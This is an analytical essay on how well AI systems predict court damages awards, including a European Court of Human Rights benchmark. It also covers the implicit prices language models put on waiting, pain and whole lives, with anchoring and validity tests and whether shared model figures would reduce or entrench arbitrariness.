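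Even good extraction would need checking. If a model gets each of the 30 items in a decision right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, about 26% of decisions will contain at least one mistake. A wrong postcode would hardly matter, but missing a 40% reduction would badly distort the recorded award. Six jurists could do much more good by annotating a random sample without seeing the model's answers than by correcting every decision. The ministry could then use their annotations to publish the error rate for each item.

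A model might also fill in a missing item. If a judgment mentions three operations and six weeks in hospital but gives no pain score, a model could easily estimate 4 out of 7. The estimate might often be close, but if the model underrated pain that involves little treatment, victims with that kind of pain would appear to have received generous awards for mild suffering. The reference would then be too low for people whose experts had scored the same pain correctly. The database should therefore mark such scores as estimates and leave them out of the official ranges unless tests show that they are accurate.

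The missing scores are often in the medical experts' reports, which the court had but did not quote in full. Collecting those reports would improve the reference more than a better model could. It would also give the ministry records far more intimate than the judgments that La Quadrature du Net went to court over.

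## How well models predict awards at the European Court of Human Rights

Language models can already do much of the reading that the DataJust team could not manage. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, used one to help extract awards for nonpecuniary harm from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They then tested how well various systems could predict those awards. Their benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems, contains 14,575 judgments.

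The Court decides complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, for instance by detaining someone unlawfully or failing to investigate a death. If it finds a violation, it can order the state to pay the person who complained. It sets the sum for nonpecuniary harm "on an equitable basis", without a published tariff, and doesn't have to explain the figure in detail. It also considers economic conditions in the country, so similar violations can lead to different awards in different countries.

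### What the systems could see

For each case, a system received:

- the country, the year, the type of judicial panel and similar details
- the Court's account of the facts
- the rights that the state had violated
- the size of the country's economy, in total and per person.

Some systems got a short list of features, such as the number of applicants, their age group and how long the violation lasted, instead of the facts. This cut the average input from 1,945 words to 102.

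The researchers withheld the sum the applicant claimed, the government's reply, the Court's reasoning on compensation and its order to pay. Any of these could have revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it. But they did give the systems the Court's finding of a violation, so the systems only had to predict the amount.

Pu and colleagues started with 18,367 judgments in English. They dropped those without a violation and those whose award they could not separate from money for financial loss or legal costs, and split the rest by date. Systems that needed training learned from the oldest 10,217 cases, which ran from 1968 to July 2019. The researchers used the next 1,461 to choose settings and the latest 2,897, from December 2021 to March 2026, to test the systems.

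Splitting the cases by date resembles real use, since a lawyer predicting a new award has only past awards to go on. But the Court publishes its judgments online, so a language model's original training data may still include some of the test judgments. The test would then overstate how well the model predicts new awards.

### Slightly better than guessing the same sum every time

The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and actual awards. Suppose a system predicts €5,000, €8,000 and €10,000 in three cases, and the Court awards nothing, €6,000 and €40,000. The gaps are €5,000, €2,000 and €30,000, so the mean absolute error is about €12,300.

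The median award in the training cases was €3,200. Guessing that amount for every test case would have given a mean absolute error of €11,006. The best system, CatBoost, had an error of €9,881, only 10.2% lower. CatBoost builds many decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about a case's features, and each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

| System | Mean absolute error | Median error | Within 50% of the award |
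|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, using the list of features | €9,881 | €2,315 | 17% |
| BGE-M3, using similar past cases | €10,177 | €3,150 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with a reasoning prompt | €10,782 | €4,500 | 31% |
| Always guessing €3,200 | €11,006 | €3,200 | Not reported |
| Always guessing zero | €11,713 | €3,400 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 with a reasoning prompt | €16,266 | €5,000 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 without one | €25,438 | €4,800 | 37% |

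The researchers used BGE-M3, a text-matching model, to find up to 20 earlier cases with similar facts, and took the median award in those cases as the prediction. CatBoost's lead over this simple method is small enough that it could be due to chance.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse on the main measure than guessing the same amount in every case. A reasoning prompt took it through five steps: identify the important facts, consider whether the award might be zero, assess the harm, decide how to treat several applicants, and settle on an amount. With this prompt, the mean absolute error fell by more than a third, but the median error rose slightly. The prompt seems to have prevented some very large errors without improving ordinary predictions.

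The last column of the table almost reverses the ranking. A third of the test awards were zero, so someone who always guesses zero gets a third of the cases exactly right. CatBoost came within 50% of the award only about half as often, probably because it tended to predict amounts between the possible outcomes. If a case might bring either nothing or €6,500, a guess of €2,000 is never very far off in euros, but it is wrong by more than half either way. GPT-5.4 came within 50% in slightly more than half of the cases in which the Court awarded money, so its typical predictions were much better than its average error suggests.

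Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, had the lowest average error of the language models that worked from a prompt alone, but its lead over the constant guess could be due to chance. Its average error was lower than GPT-5.4's mainly because it made fewer very large errors. It was worse than GPT-5.4 at predicting which cases would bring larger awards. On a scale where 1 means ranking the cases perfectly and 0 means no relationship, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.18, GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 and CatBoost scored 0.53.

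CatBoost had an advantage over both language models in the table because it learned from more than 10,000 past awards. The language models had to guess what sums the Court normally orders, like jurors who have never seen an award. Knowing the usual amounts would not have corrected all their errors, because they also ranked the cases poorly.

Pu and colleagues gave some models up to five similar past cases, with the awards and the Court's reasons. This resembles the comparable-case guidance that made mock jurors' awards less extreme. The past cases reduced the error of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, from €16,748 to €11,674. But they increased GPT-5.4's error from €16,266 to €22,051, so they don't reliably help a language model.

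### Zero awards, huge awards and ninety applicants

Zero awards were hard to predict because they often have nothing to do with how badly the applicant suffered. Across the whole dataset, the Court gave these reasons for most of them:

- In 58% of zero awards, it held that its finding of a violation was sufficient redress.
- In 36%, the applicant had not claimed anything for nonpecuniary harm.
- In about 5%, the applicant had not supported the claim properly or had broken the rules for making it, for instance by missing the deadline.

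GPT-5.4 almost never correctly predicted an award of zero. A system built on another model, MiniMax-M2.7, predicted an average of €21,977 in cases where the Court awarded nothing. The Court may award nothing because a lawyer missed a deadline, which an account of the client's unlawful detention is unlikely to mention. Zero awards also became more common, rising from 22% of the training cases to 33% of the test cases, so a system that had learned the old rate would predict too few.

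Only 118 of the 2,897 test awards exceeded €50,000, but they accounted for about half of CatBoost's total error. Its predictions for these cases were off by €125,816 on average. Without them, its mean absolute error would have been about €5,000.

Some of the worst mistakes came from multiplying by the number of applicants. The Court often sets one sum for a whole case, and the reasoning prompt told models not to multiply. In a case with 90 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, exactly €5,000 each, but the Court awarded €12,500 in total. In another case, with 195 applicants, the same model predicted €1.5 million and the Court awarded €7,500. An error that large adds about €515 to a system's average error over the whole test.

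Pu and colleagues think part of the problem is how language models are trained. They learn to predict the next piece of text, and the penalty for writing "€500,000" instead of "€5,000" isn't proportional to the difference in money. The researchers suggest training methods that make it proportional, or a two-stage system that first predicts whether the award will be zero and, if not, predicts its size. But they acknowledge that predicting zero awards would be difficult while the reasons for them remain hidden.

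They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-20B, MiniMax-M2.7 and three versions of Qwen3.5, but no Claude or Gemini models. AI companies have since released stronger models, whose results on this benchmark don't seem to be public yet. A newer model might well avoid predicting separate awards for 90 people when the Court would set one sum, but it still couldn't infer from the facts alone that an applicant had made no claim.

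### Adding the claim and the Court's reasoning

In the most revealing test, an extra one, two agents received some of the withheld material: what the applicants had claimed and the Court's reasoning on compensation, though not the final sum. Agents are language models that can take several steps and use tools before answering. These two could search past cases and consult a collection of legal guidance.

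| Agent | Error with the normal input | Error with claims and reasoning added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | €18,220 | €8,810 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | €16,571 | €8,819 |

The errors roughly halved when the researchers added the claims and the Court's reasoning at the same time. This doesn't show that the claimed sum largely determines the award, because the reasoning often states outright that the Court will award nothing. The experiments on anchoring did, however, find that higher requests produce higher awards.

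Recognizing zero awards could explain most of the improvement. Cases with a zero award contributed about €7,230 to MiniMax-M2.7's original average error of €16,571. If the agent had predicted all of those cases correctly and done no better on any other, its error would have fallen to about €9,340. With the added material, its error fell to €8,819. Both agents then identified the zero awards almost perfectly, but they still missed about half of the positive awards by more than 50%.

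Either the claims or the reasoning can reveal that the award was zero, because the Court normally awards nothing if there is no claim, and it awards nothing if it writes that finding a violation is enough. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the agents with the claims alone and with the reasoning alone. Suppose the error were €16,600 with neither, €12,000 with only the claims, €9,000 with only the reasoning and €8,800 with both. The claims would reduce the error by €4,600 on their own, but by only €200 for an agent that already had the reasoning, because much of the information overlaps.

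The sum claimed can help predict an award even without the court's reasons. *What Is Stressful About Medical Liability?* found that in cases of fatal medical negligence, the sum claimed accounted for about 59% of the variation in awards, although courts gave only 18% of the amount claimed on average. As with the requests in Taiwan, though, a claim that helps a system predict an award may not have influenced the judges.

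### Why earlier studies reported better results

Several earlier attempts to predict awards looked much more successful. They usually reported R², which compares a system's squared errors with those from always guessing the average award:

R² = 1 − (system's squared error / squared error from guessing the average).

A perfect system scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0. A system that does worse scores below 0, as GPT-5.4 did on the Strasbourg cases.

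| Awards | Size of dataset | Information used | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in car accidents, Taiwan | 483 claimants | Details of the case, including the sum claimed | 0.73 |
| Airline complaints, Brazil | 928 judgments | The judgment, including the judge's reasoning | 0.78 |
| Road injuries, England | 88 cases | How long the worst injury lasted | 0.53 |
| Human rights violations, Strasbourg | 14,575 judgments | The facts and other details, without claims or reasoning on compensation | 0.20 |

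The Strasbourg score is the R² of ModernBERT, a language model that Pu and colleagues trained on the Court's past awards. CatBoost had the lowest mean absolute error, but its R² was only 0.09. R² squares the errors, so it depends heavily on the few very large awards.

Hsieh, Chen and Sun (2021), in *Legal Judgment Prediction Based on Machine Learning*, predicted what a district court in Taiwan would award bereaved relatives for mental suffering. Their best system was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The sum claimed, which legally caps the award in Taiwan, was the most useful predictor. The victim's age also mattered, and they noted earlier findings that courts tend to award less when the victim was older.

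The test Hsieh and colleagues used was probably too easy. They treated each relative as a separate example and put a random 30% of them in the test set, so one of two sisters suing over their father's death could be in the training set and the other in the test set. The system could then learn from one sister's award to predict the other's, which would not be possible in a new case. Yet the researchers thought a good prediction model might even replace judges.

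The Brazilian study covered flight delays, lost baggage and similar complaints in a small claims court. Dal Pont, Sabo and colleagues (2023), in *Regression applied to legal judgments to predict compensation for immaterial damage*, reported a mean absolute error of 803 reais, about 13% of the average award of 6,344 reais. They hoped that an estimate at the start of a lawsuit would encourage the passenger and the airline to settle, but their system used the judge's reasoning, which isn't available that early.

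Dal Pont and colleagues also used only cases in which the passenger won compensation, so the system was never tested on cases with no award. They removed unusual cases from the test data as well as the training data, and reported the best result from 80 versions of their method. Each choice makes the score look better. In the Strasbourg data, removing the 118 largest awards would have halved CatBoost's average error without improving any prediction.

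The English result is more modest but easier to interpret. *AI-powered decision-making in facilitating insurance claim dispute resolution* (2023) found that the duration of the worst injury predicted about half the variation in the sums judges awarded. Awards rose with duration but gradually leveled off. This is plausible, because English judges work from guidelines and the cases were all road accidents. With only 88 cases, though, the share predicted could easily have been different in another sample.

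These differences make it impossible to conclude that Taiwanese or Brazilian judges are more predictable than those in Strasbourg. A fair comparison would have to use the same kinds of information, include zero awards and unusual cases, and test every system on later judgments.

### When a different sum isn't a mistake

A prediction can differ from the Court's award and still be fair. Suppose any award from €5,000 to €8,000 would be reasonable for a period of unlawful detention, and the Court chooses €5,000. The benchmark counts a prediction of €7,500 as an error of €2,500, although another panel of judges might have awarded €7,500. Pu and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that future tests score predictions against a range.

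Disagreement between judges also limits how accurate any system can be. If two panels deciding the same cases separately would differ by €4,000 on average, even the best possible forecaster would have a mean absolute error of at least €2,000, because one prediction can't match both panels. The Court normally decides a case once, so nobody knows how large this unavoidable error is. Pu and colleagues also didn't ask experienced human rights lawyers to predict the same awards, so it is hard to say whether €9,881 is a poor result or close to the best anyone could do from the facts alone.

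The most useful measure depends on what someone wants to know. A government budgeting for thousands of awards cares about the total, so huge errors matter a great deal. A single applicant probably cares more about the chance of getting nothing and the usual range of awards otherwise. An average error gives neither, but a system could forecast, for example, "a 30% chance of no award, and otherwise probably €4,000 to €9,000". Researchers could then check whether about 30% of the cases given that forecast ended with no award.

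Pu and colleagues warn against using model predictions to advise applicants, anchor settlements or inform court decisions. Their warning is justified for the systems they tested. CatBoost's average error is about three times the median award in the training cases, and an applicant who relied on GPT-5.4 would almost never be told that the Court might award nothing.

They also worry that models trained on past awards will repeat the Court's choices about whose suffering deserves recognition. Better accuracy wouldn't solve this. If the Court usually gave one group €5,000 and another €10,000 for the same mistreatment, a model that predicted both sums exactly would reproduce the unfairness.

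This is a strong reason to keep predictions away from judges, who can change what the Court awards, but a weaker reason to keep accurate forecasts from applicants. Someone deciding whether to accept €2,000 from a government would benefit from knowing that the Court usually awards €5,000 in such cases, even if a fair award would be €10,000.

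## The prices language models put on discomfort and life

A language model's choices can imply a price for a discomfort. Unlike a predicted court award, which anyone can check against the actual award, this price can't be checked against any record. For example, an AI assistant that manages someone's appointments might be offered €5 if the user waits an extra hour. By accepting or refusing, the assistant implicitly judges whether an hour of the user's time is worth more than €5, although nobody asked it to.

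Researchers find the price by making the same offer many times with different sums. These are invented results for ten tries at each sum:

| Offer for an hour's wait | €1 | €2 | €4 | €8 | €16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times accepted | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The model usually refuses €4 and usually accepts €8, so its price is somewhere in between. To use all the answers, researchers fit an S-shaped curve:

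probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × offer)).

The price is the offer that the model accepts half the time, which is −a / b. Here a = −3 and b = 0.5 fit the answers well and give a price of €6. With a larger b, the model would switch more abruptly from refusing to accepting.

A price found this way is closest to the model's own valuation, though it may partly reflect a guess about what the user would want. It is also the price for agreeing to a discomfort in advance. An injured person never had the chance to refuse, so even a perfectly consistent price would not settle how much compensation they should get.

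### An hour's wait and an electric shock

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, applied this method to six leading models of the time. They told each model that a user relied on it to make all their decisions, and offered between €0.10 and €1,000 for four inconveniences:

- waiting longer for an appointment
- walking to an appointment that had moved
- waiting longer for a food delivery, with nothing to eat at home
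- taking a painful but harmless electric shock in an experiment, at a given percentage of the most pain the user would tolerate.

| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60 minutes of hunger | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
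| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | Under €0.10 | Over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Claude's price for the one-hour wait was about 55 times Gemini's, and GPT-4o's price for the shock was about 140 times Llama's. Mixtral's answer to the shock was no at every sum offered.

Jurors seem to disagree more about the dollar scale than about which cases are worse. GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about both. GPT-4o priced the shock at more than six times the hour of hunger, while Claude priced it at less than a tenth of the hour of hunger, so multiplying each model's prices by a constant would not reconcile them.

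Some choices were strange. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. Most of the models sometimes refused free money, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that the offer was suspicious. People distrust such offers too. DeepSeek and Llama also sometimes refused round sums such as €10 or €100 while accepting sums close to them, which is harder to explain in human terms.

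### Newer models and 193 countries

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) repeated the waiting test on five newer models. The researchers varied the user's country across all 193 members of the United Nations, offered between $1 and $25 for an hour's delay, and worded the question in three ways. The table gives average prices for three continents.

| Model | Africa | South America | Europe |
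|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $1.60 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $3.00 | $6.60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.60 | $6.50 | $8.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $16.80 | $20.70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $15.40 | $18.50 |

For a European user, the highest price is about three times the lowest. The researchers recorded any price below $1 as $1 and any price above $25 as $25, so the gap could not have exceeded 25-fold. The 55-fold gap among the older models was wider, but that difference does not by itself show progress.

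All five models put the highest price on Europeans' time. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a country's average income accounted for more than 80% of the variation in price. That makes some sense for waiting, because an hour away from work costs a high earner more. It is much harder to justify for pain, since a toothache presumably hurts as much in Lagos as in Geneva. An assistant that applied the pattern to injuries would accept lower settlements for people in poorer countries. However, the European Court of Human Rights does consider economic conditions when it sets awards. He and colleagues take no position on which differences are fair.

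Their experiment did not include the electric shock, so it doesn't show whether newer models agree more about pain.

### Choosing between whole lives

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which studied much bigger trade-offs. The team wrote 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long, covering a person's work, income, family, hobbies and death. They showed pairs of stories to 2,907 Americans, weighted to represent the country's adults, and asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They also gave the same choices to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which answered in the role of an adult American, sometimes at once and sometimes after reasoning.

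Two people shown the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4's choice matched a person's about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. The researchers report these results as correlations of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.36, which here equal the share of matching choices minus the share of differing ones.

Without any special insight, a model can predict a person's choice better than another person's choice does, by always naming the option most people prefer. Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer life A to life B. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always names A agrees with people 80% of the time.

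People's answers are also noisy. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people in effect answered at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 answering at once and 6% after reasoning. With the noise removed, an average of 80% of people preferred the more popular life in a pair. GPT-5.4 identified the more popular life in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered at once and 92% when it reasoned first, though each estimate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

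GPT-5.4 can't have copied these preferences from the survey, because the researchers had not published its results when they ran the model. It must have learned something about people's preferences from other writing or later training.

#### Where the valuations agreed

The researchers randomly varied five details of the stories: income, age at death, hardship at work, good health before the final illness, and year of birth. They could then express the value of each of the others in terms of income:

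value of a detail = its effect on choices / the effect of income on choices.

They also valued everything else in each story as a bundle, including relationships, career and cause of death. When GPT-5.4 answered at once, its valuations of these bundles accounted for 84% of the variation in people's valuations and matched them one for one on average. When it reasoned first, its valuations accounted for only 58% of the variation.

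| Detail | GPT-5.4 answering at once | GPT-5.4 after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | About 45% above people's valuation | About 127% above |
| Hardship at work | About 32% below | About 75% above |
| Good health | People's answers too noisy to compare | People's answers too noisy to compare |
| Year of birth | People's answers too noisy to compare | People's answers too noisy to compare |

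Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting choices but worse at matching prices. It also raised the model's own price for a longer life by more than half. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking parts of a story, while weighing income against length of life may depend more on intuition.

#### What this leaves out for injury claims

The researchers could not compare two of the details, including health, which is the one closest to an injury. The sentence about health only described someone as being in good health before their last illness, and it had no clear effect on people's choices. The researchers did not vary chronic pain, disfigurement or the death of a child.

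They also did not ask how much money would compensate someone for an injury that had already happened. A reader comparing two finished lives can consider a career and a bad back together and choose the other life, which an injured person can't do. The injured person may also have adapted to the injury, or come to resent it, in ways the reader would not imagine.

These valuations are proportions of income, so a court that used them to set an award would also have to decide whether to apply them to the claimant's income or to the same income for everyone. If avoiding a hardship is worth 10% of income, using the claimant's income would give $3,000 a year to someone who earns $30,000 and $20,000 a year to someone who earns $200,000.

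The results are also averages. GPT-5.4's predictions did not meaningfully improve when it was told a person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and even their attitudes to money, risk and a long life. A model like this might estimate what Americans in general would give up to avoid a stiff wrist, but there is little reason to trust its estimate for a particular violinist.

### Hotel rooms and cancer treatment

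In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models act as travel assistants and choose between two hotel rooms 240 times. The rooms differed in price and several other features, so the researchers could calculate how much the models would pay for each feature. For example, if a harbor view raises a room's score by 0.6 and every extra HK$100 lowers it by 0.2, the view is worth HK$300. They compared the results with an earlier survey of people about rooms at a Hong Kong hotel.

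| Feature | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | HK$771 | HK$264 | HK$116 | HK$511 |
| Access to the hotel club | HK$437 | HK$849 | HK$1,349 | HK$1,874 |
| Free cancellation | HK$122 | HK$439 | HK$712 | HK$1,616 |

All three models valued the view less than people did, and the club and cancellation more. Gemini, the newest, came closest to people on those two features but not on the view. Reusens and colleagues also tried several smaller models but left them out of the main results, partly because they tended to choose whichever room came first.

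Tests of language models on the health-state weights behind QALYs are hard to find. The closest is *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues. They built 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient chose between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the rest with about 70% accuracy, where chance was 50%. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%. So GPT-4 could learn something about a patient's priorities, but only from many of that patient's own decisions, which an injury claim wouldn't normally contain.

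Models, like people, may be better at ranking harms than at pricing them. *UtilityBench* (2026) compared how models and 25 people ranked 1,500 consequences of errors by severity, and found a correlation of 0.71. Agreement improved as the researchers combined more judgements. The correlation is for harms in general, so a model could still misjudge particular injuries.

### What moves the price

A price for an injury should change with the injury, and perhaps with the person's circumstances. Cedro and colleagues tested whether other things changed it too, by asking about the same hour's wait in ten other ways. These are some of the results:

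| Version of the question | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in English | €0.96 | €5.32 | €11.09 |
| The user asks in the first person | €0.92 | €2.49 | €6.74 |
| The user is a woman | €0.96 | €6.39 | €8.87 |
| The user is a man | €0.96 | €6.15 | €8.57 |
| In Dutch | €1.72 | €10.88 | €29.99 |
| In Chinese | Over €1,000 | €4.76 | €5.94 |

Whether the user was a man or a woman made little difference to these models' prices, but two of them changed their price when the question mentioned the user's gender at all. Language had the largest effects. Llama's price hardly changed in the other English versions of the question, but in Chinese the model refused even €1,000, which the cost of living can't explain. In one case, changing a single space in the question made Gemini 2.0 Flash switch from accepting to refusing.

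Some newer models are less sensitive to wording. In the test by He and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave similar prices for all three wordings. Mistral Large 3's averages for the continents, however, ranged from about $9 to $18 under two of the wordings, while under the third it gave $25 for all 193 countries.

Information about the user can change a price enormously. Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was on a business trip and that the company would pay for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The implied value of club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The second figure is so large because the calculation divides by the effect of cost on the model's choices, which was close to zero, so it should not be read as a real price. When the user was a student traveling on a tight budget, Gemini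 chose the cheapest room every time.

Some response to such information is sensible, because the student does care more about money. The length of a description is a worse reason for a price to change. Cutting the explanation of what the club offered roughly halved the value all three models gave it. Adding a few words about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled Gemini's value for the view and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. If the same is true of injury figures, a claimant who describes pain vividly will get a higher figure than one with the same pain who writes "my wrist hurts".

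Other studies had similar results. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred equal splits in simple games about sharing money, but that hiding the social setting changed their choices. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep et al. (2026) gave leading models a decision task designed for people and found that nudges affected their choices.

#### Anchors in the question

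A number in the question can also anchor a model's answer, as a lawyer's request anchors jurors. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six open-source models and found that numbers in the prompt mostly pulled the models' answers towards those numbers, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem when models that grade other work see an earlier score.

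A model's resistance to an anchor seems to depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models could resist an anchor when they were confident but wrong, and gave way when their confidence was low, even if they were right. This is a bad sign for valuing pain and grief, because there is no well-known correct sum for a model to be confident about.

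The size of the effect is easy to measure. A researcher could describe the same broken wrist twice, mentioning an insurer's offer of £10,000 in one version and £40,000 in the other. If the model's figures were £16,000 and £25,000, the effect would be

(25,000 − 16,000) / (40,000 − 10,000) = 0.3.

A result of 0 would mean the offer had no influence, and 1 would mean the model's figure moved as much as the offer did. A small effect could be reasonable because an insurer's offer contains some information about the claim, but a number unrelated to the injury, such as the claim's reference number, should have no effect.

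### Testing a price that has no right answer

Economists have long had to judge valuations of things nobody buys, such as a cleaner river. They survey people about how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, and they have developed tests of whether the answers are credible. Alexander and Kling (2026) argue in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that the same tests suit language models, because many questions people ask the models have no correct answer to check against.

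They tried the tests on six models, using a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for an improvement that would cost between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax for five years. Theory gives three predictions:

- support should fall as the tax rises
- a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it includes, which economists call a scope test
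- richer households should be willing to pay more.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the first test. In the first round, with a household income of $75,000, it recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even at a cost of $3,000 a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did better but failed part of the scope test. In five of eight comparisons, they valued improving a whole region less than improving the local area inside it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test the researchers could score.

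The newest models' values still differed from people's. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times those in the human survey, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. Their values also rose faster with income than people's usually do.

Applied to the prices of discomfort and life, the tests give mixed results:

| Test | Question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical validity | Does the price respond to what should matter, and ignore what shouldn't? | GPT-5.4 valued longer lives and higher incomes, as people do. Older models refused free money, and language changed their prices. |
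| Convergent validity | Do different ways of measuring the price agree? | GPT-5.4's price for a longer life rose by more than half when it reasoned first. |
| Reliability | Does the same question get the same answer again? | GPT-5.4 repeated its choices between lives more consistently than people did. |
| Criterion validity | Does what the model says match what it does? | Ten models' stated feelings about winning and losing money did not fully match their choices. |
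| Incentive compatibility | Does the setup reward telling the user what they want to hear? | None of these studies compared a claimant's question with an insurer's. |

The result on stated feelings comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). The researchers elicited feelings and choices in different ways, which may partly explain the mismatch between them, so the mismatch is weak evidence that models act against what they say.

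The scope test is probably the most useful one for injuries, because it doesn't require knowing the right sum. Two years of wrist pain should bring a larger award than two months, and an injury that causes both pain and scarring should bring at least as much as the pain alone. The 2025 models do poorly on this test. Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly two-thirds of the user's tolerance, so they hardly distinguished mild shocks from quite painful ones. Refusing a sum that involves no wait but accepting the same sum for a short wait is a clearer failure, because the first offer gives the same money without the wait.

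Alexander and Kling point out that failing a scope test matters more when the model is an adviser. People who fail one may just be tired or confused, but an adviser who recommends paying less for something strictly better has made a mistake. A model would make that kind of mistake if it put a lower figure on the wrist with a scar than on the same wrist without one, whatever the right amounts are.

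Passing a scope test shows only that a model's answers are consistent with each other. The model might be applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, without weighing anything in the description. Very different scales can also pass. The English common law awards for whiplash and the tariff that replaced them both rise with the length of the injury, so a model that reproduced either would pass.

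## Would shared figures reduce arbitrariness or entrench one view?

If most courts, insurers and claimants took their figures from the same few language models, people with the same injury would probably get more similar sums. But a model that undervalued a harm such as depression would undervalue it for everybody. That would matter less if people could see the values behind a figure and change them. The table compares the eight cases on these points.

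| Case | What the figure meant | Who chose the values in it | Were they public? | Who could revise them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury awards | The jury's own valuation | Jurors, one case at a time | The award was, the reasons were not | A judge or appeal court, in that case only |
| Lawyers' requests | The sum one side wanted | The claimant's lawyer | Yes, the jury heard the request | The lawyer, in the next case |
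| Past awards and tariffs | Earlier awards or scheduled amounts | Earlier juries, judges or ministers | Yes | Judges or ministers, often with parliament |
| QALYs | A welfare estimate | People in surveys, and whoever set the price of a QALY | Mostly | Researchers for the weights, a government or court for the price |
| Colossus | A sum claimants would probably accept | The insurer | No | The insurer, under some pressure from regulators |
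| DataJust | A predicted award | Appeal judges in past cases | The ministry planned to publish the results | The ministry |
| Strasbourg benchmark | A predicted award | The Court's judges | The awards were, the reasons only partly | Only the Court |
| Language models' prices | Closest to the model's own valuation | Probably nobody deliberately | Only where researchers tested for them | The developer |

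Outsiders can't look up the values that Colossus and language models assign to pain, and a single company can change them. An insurer that tuned Colossus knew it was setting a price for pain, but a developer could change a language model's price by accident while training the model to be better at something else.

A jury that undervalues a scar harms one claimant, and a tariff that does so harms claimants in one country. A popular AI model that makes the same mistake could harm claimants in every country where people ask it for figures.

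### Large errors that cancel and small errors that add up

Suppose the right award for an injury is $100,000 (the numbers here are invented). Separate juries are right on average, but each is off by $40,000, so half the claimants get $60,000 and half get $140,000. A model's figures are $20,000 too low on average but vary by only $5,000 either way, so claimants get $75,000 or $85,000.

The typical error per case is the square root of bias² + variance:

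- juries: √(0² + 40,000²) = $40,000
- model: √(20,000² + 5,000²) = $20,616.

By this measure the model is about twice as accurate, but over 1,000 cases its figures underpay claimants by about $20 million. The juries' errors nearly cancel out, and if those errors are independent, their total award would typically be off by about $1.3 million in either direction.

A claimant has only one case, so high and low awards don't average out for them. The unlucky half get $60,000 from a jury, less than anyone would get under the model. Someone who can't afford a low award might sensibly choose the model, even though juries pay $20,000 more on average. An insurer that handles all 1,000 cases doesn't need to worry about luck and would save $20 million under the model. It would also have less reason to press its customers to prevent injuries.

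Typical error is a lenient test of bias. If the model's figures were $39,000 too low on average, its typical error would still be smaller than the juries', but claimants would receive $39 million too little in total.

A consistent error is easy to correct once people know about it. Adding $20,000 to each of the model's figures would reduce its typical error to $5,000. Nobody can correct the juries this way, because nobody knows before a verdict whether a jury will award too much or too little. This is a good reason to prefer a consistent system, even a biased one, if someone can and will correct the bias.

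This assumes a standard that makes $100,000 the right award. If the right award were $80,000, the model would have no bias and the juries would be awarding $20 million too much in total. The figures alone would show only that juries award $20,000 more per case than the model suggests, not which of the two is wrong.

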